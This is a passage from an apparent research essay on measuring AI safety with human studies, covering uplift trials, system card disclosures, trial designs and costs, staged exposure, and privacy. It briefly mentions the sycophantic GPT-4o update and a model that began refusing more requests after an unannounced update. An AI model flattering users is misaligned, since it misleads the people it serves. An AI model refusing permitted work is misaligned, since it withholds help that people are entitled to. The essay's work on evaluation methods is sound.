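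Small samples are common in uplift studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. The median study had 110 participants, and only three of the 16 had more than 1,000. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, proposes combining numerical results with detailed observation, because such trials will probably be too small for ordinary statistical tests. Such evidence can give a developer good reason to worry or to run a larger trial, but it can't support a claim that specifies a maximum rate.

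### What system cards disclose

Developers describe a new model's safety tests in a system card or model card, sometimes with a separate safety report. The evidence from human evaluations in these documents varies a lot.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model does not reach the company's danger level for manipulation. The company relied mainly on an earlier round of the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, which had 610 Prolific participants in the United Kingdom. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot told to persuade them, and 189 read cards. The report gives the sample sizes, conditions, outcomes and ethics review, but its account of the experiment omits the length of the conversations and the number of people excluded.

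Gemini 3 Pro was more persuasive than the cards on most measures but not significantly more persuasive than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two models are equally persuasive. Even with 421 people per model, a test would miss a rise from 40% to 46% in the share who changed their minds more than half the time it was run. The British sample was another limit, because results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons in the later experiments.

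For biological risks, the company also considered early results from a laboratory trial that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, probably the one by Hong and colleagues. It called the results a useful signal but noted that they came from a previous model. Such evidence loses value with each release, because a more capable model may help people the old one could not.

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its evidence comes from difficult requests in real use and from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke failures. Red-teamers supply hard test cases, but their work doesn't show how the replies affect ordinary users. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

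Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two biology uplift trials and expert red-teaming. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described one model released with two levels of safeguards. Fable has extra protections in areas such as biology. An uplift trial with Mythos could show what the model can help people do, but testing whether Fable's protections hold would need a separate trial. A safety claim should therefore specify the level of safeguards as well as the model.

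One expert told Paskov and colleagues that model cards often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned something complex. Three of the 16 studies covered in the interviews will probably never become public, for commercial or security reasons. Some secrecy is justified, because a full description of a dangerous task could help someone carry it out. But readers can't judge a claim without the number of participants, the time they had, the exclusions and the margin of error, and publishing these details carries little of that risk.

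### Three protocols

A developer rarely needs every component at once. The table describes three designs of increasing cost, assuming participants are paid £2.25 per session, as in HUMAINE.

| | Screening study | Comparative trial | Longitudinal panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,000 crowdworkers, one session each | 2,300 users, one session each, randomly split between two versions | 2,000 users, 20 sessions each over four weeks, half with a comparison assistant |
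| How researchers find harm | Participants report it, experts check the reports, and planted failures measure what participants miss | Experts read every transcript without knowing the version | Researchers measure behaviour and well-being before, during and after |
| Participants' pay | £2,250 | About £5,200 | £90,000 |
| A claim it can support | Fewer than 1% of these sessions contained the kinds of harm that were planted | The new version gives dangerous advice less often than the old one on these topics | Four weeks of use raised average dependence by no more than a stated amount, compared with the other assistant |
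| A claim it cannot support | The assistant rarely harms its users | The new version is safe over months of use | The assistant never contributes to a crisis |

The screening claim holds if experts confirm no reports and participants notice at least 30% of the planted failures. The study is most useful for finding problems early, because a single confirmed failure can justify a repair whatever the true failure rate is.

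The comparative trial can detect a fall in the failure rate from 4% to 2%. It would probably miss a fall from 0.4% to 0.2%, so developers who work on rare failures also need other methods.

The four-week experiment by Kirk and colleagues is a good model for the panel. If two groups of 1,000 ended with the same average dependence, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.09 standard deviations in either direction, which would rule out all but small average effects. Groups of this size are too small to rule out rare, severe outcomes. If none of 1,000 users had a crisis, up to 0.3% of such users could still have one, which would be 30,000 people in a population of ten million.

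A study should decide in advance how to count dropouts. Hong and colleagues counted the 25 people who attended too few sessions as not having completed the tasks. This made little difference because 13 were in one group and 12 in the other. In a panel study of dependence or distress, counting dropouts as unharmed could hide the people who left because the assistant upset them, so the developer should also report the result assuming the dropouts were harmed.

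### Cost and speed

Strong designs can take a great deal of participants' time. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions each, or about 23,000 hours across all participants. HUMAINE took roughly 6,000 hours for more than 150 times as many people. No developer could repeat a trial like the laboratory one for every behaviour and every update.

A screening study can show which behaviours deserve a larger trial, and expert reading reduces the number of sessions. If a developer still can't afford the evidence for a claim of 1 in 10,000, it can publish the weaker claim that its evidence supports.

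The harder objection is that studies may take too long to keep up with new models. Google DeepMind published its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and the full manipulation experiments in March 2026. By October 2026, its *Model cards* page listed Gemini 4 Argon. Models can also change during a study. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before the laboratory trial ended, and the AI group received access to it. An expert who spoke to Paskov and colleagues found that a model had begun to refuse more requests after an unannounced update.

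A developer can keep a fixed version of a model available until a study of it ends. Paskov and colleagues report a suggestion to use gradual releases to get faster evidence about a new model. A company that can't give everyone an update on the same day can choose the first users at random and compare them with those still waiting. This costs little and includes real users. But OpenAI also compared two groups of users before releasing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, and the results looked good because it measured what people liked. A gradual release supports a safety claim only if the company measures harm, for example by having experts read a random sample of conversations from both groups.

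A study of a slow harm must last at least as long as the harm takes to appear. If dependence takes four weeks to appear, a developer that releases a model after one week of a panel study has no evidence about dependence, and should limit its safety claim to the first week of use until the study finishes.

### Exposing people to unsafe behaviour

Researchers can't ethically test a possibly harmful assistant on suicidal people. Public use of an assistant also doesn't justify exposing study participants to a version instructed to misbehave.

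Researchers can increase people's exposure to the assistant in stages. They can start with simulated users and have experts read the resulting conversations, then have paid raters read transcripts with planted failures. If the assistant does well, healthy adults can talk with it about invented products or past events, and later about their own current problems while trained staff watch for danger. People at higher risk would take part last, with a clinician present who can interrupt. Each stage should have written stopping rules. Because a clinician is present, even the final stage can't show how the assistant behaves with someone who is alone at night.

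Published trials include practical safeguards that other studies could use. Akbulut and colleagues used invented products, limited the stakes to small bonuses and submitted their plans to a Google DeepMind ethics committee led by outside academics. At the end, participants watched a video about the deception, read an explanation and had to take a quiz on it. But the researchers recorded final opinions before the explanation, so the published results don't show whether it reversed the changes in opinion. A follow-up a week later could test this.

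Hong and colleagues submitted their trial to an outside review board. Participants completed safety training, worked in a supervised laboratory and could leave without losing pay for the hours they had worked. An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risk of publishing the results. The tasks were separate stand-ins, not a complete process for making a dangerous virus. Using stand-ins made the trial acceptable, but it also means the trial can't show whether a novice could carry out the whole process.

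Leaving people out of research also has risks, because they still end up using untested assistants. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that "we have such little evidence on the effects on people." The case for a trial is strongest when the assistant is already in use, participants face no more risk than ordinary users, and someone who can help is watching.

### Privacy

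The conversations that matter most for safety are the ones people least want strangers to read. A participant who asks about stopping antidepressants may mention an employer, a partner or an earlier overdose. Developers can remove names before experts see a transcript, keep the text on a secure system and publish only totals. Outside analysts can work on the same system without taking copies away. Their access is worth arranging because honest researchers make mistakes. *Principles and Guidelines* cites evidence of significant coding errors in about a quarter of articles, even in fields that require researchers to share data and code. Akbulut and colleagues corrected some of their results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

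Participants should also be able to withdraw a conversation after it ends. This protects them but can bias the result, since people may withdraw the conversations that went worst. Researchers can count withdrawals without keeping the text. If participants withdraw 20 of 1,000 sessions and experts find no failures in the other 980, the failure rate among all 1,000 could be as high as 2%. To support the claim of fewer than 1 in 200, researchers would then need other evidence about those 20 sessions. For example, when participants withdraw a session, researchers could ask them a single question about whether the assistant gave advice that worried them.
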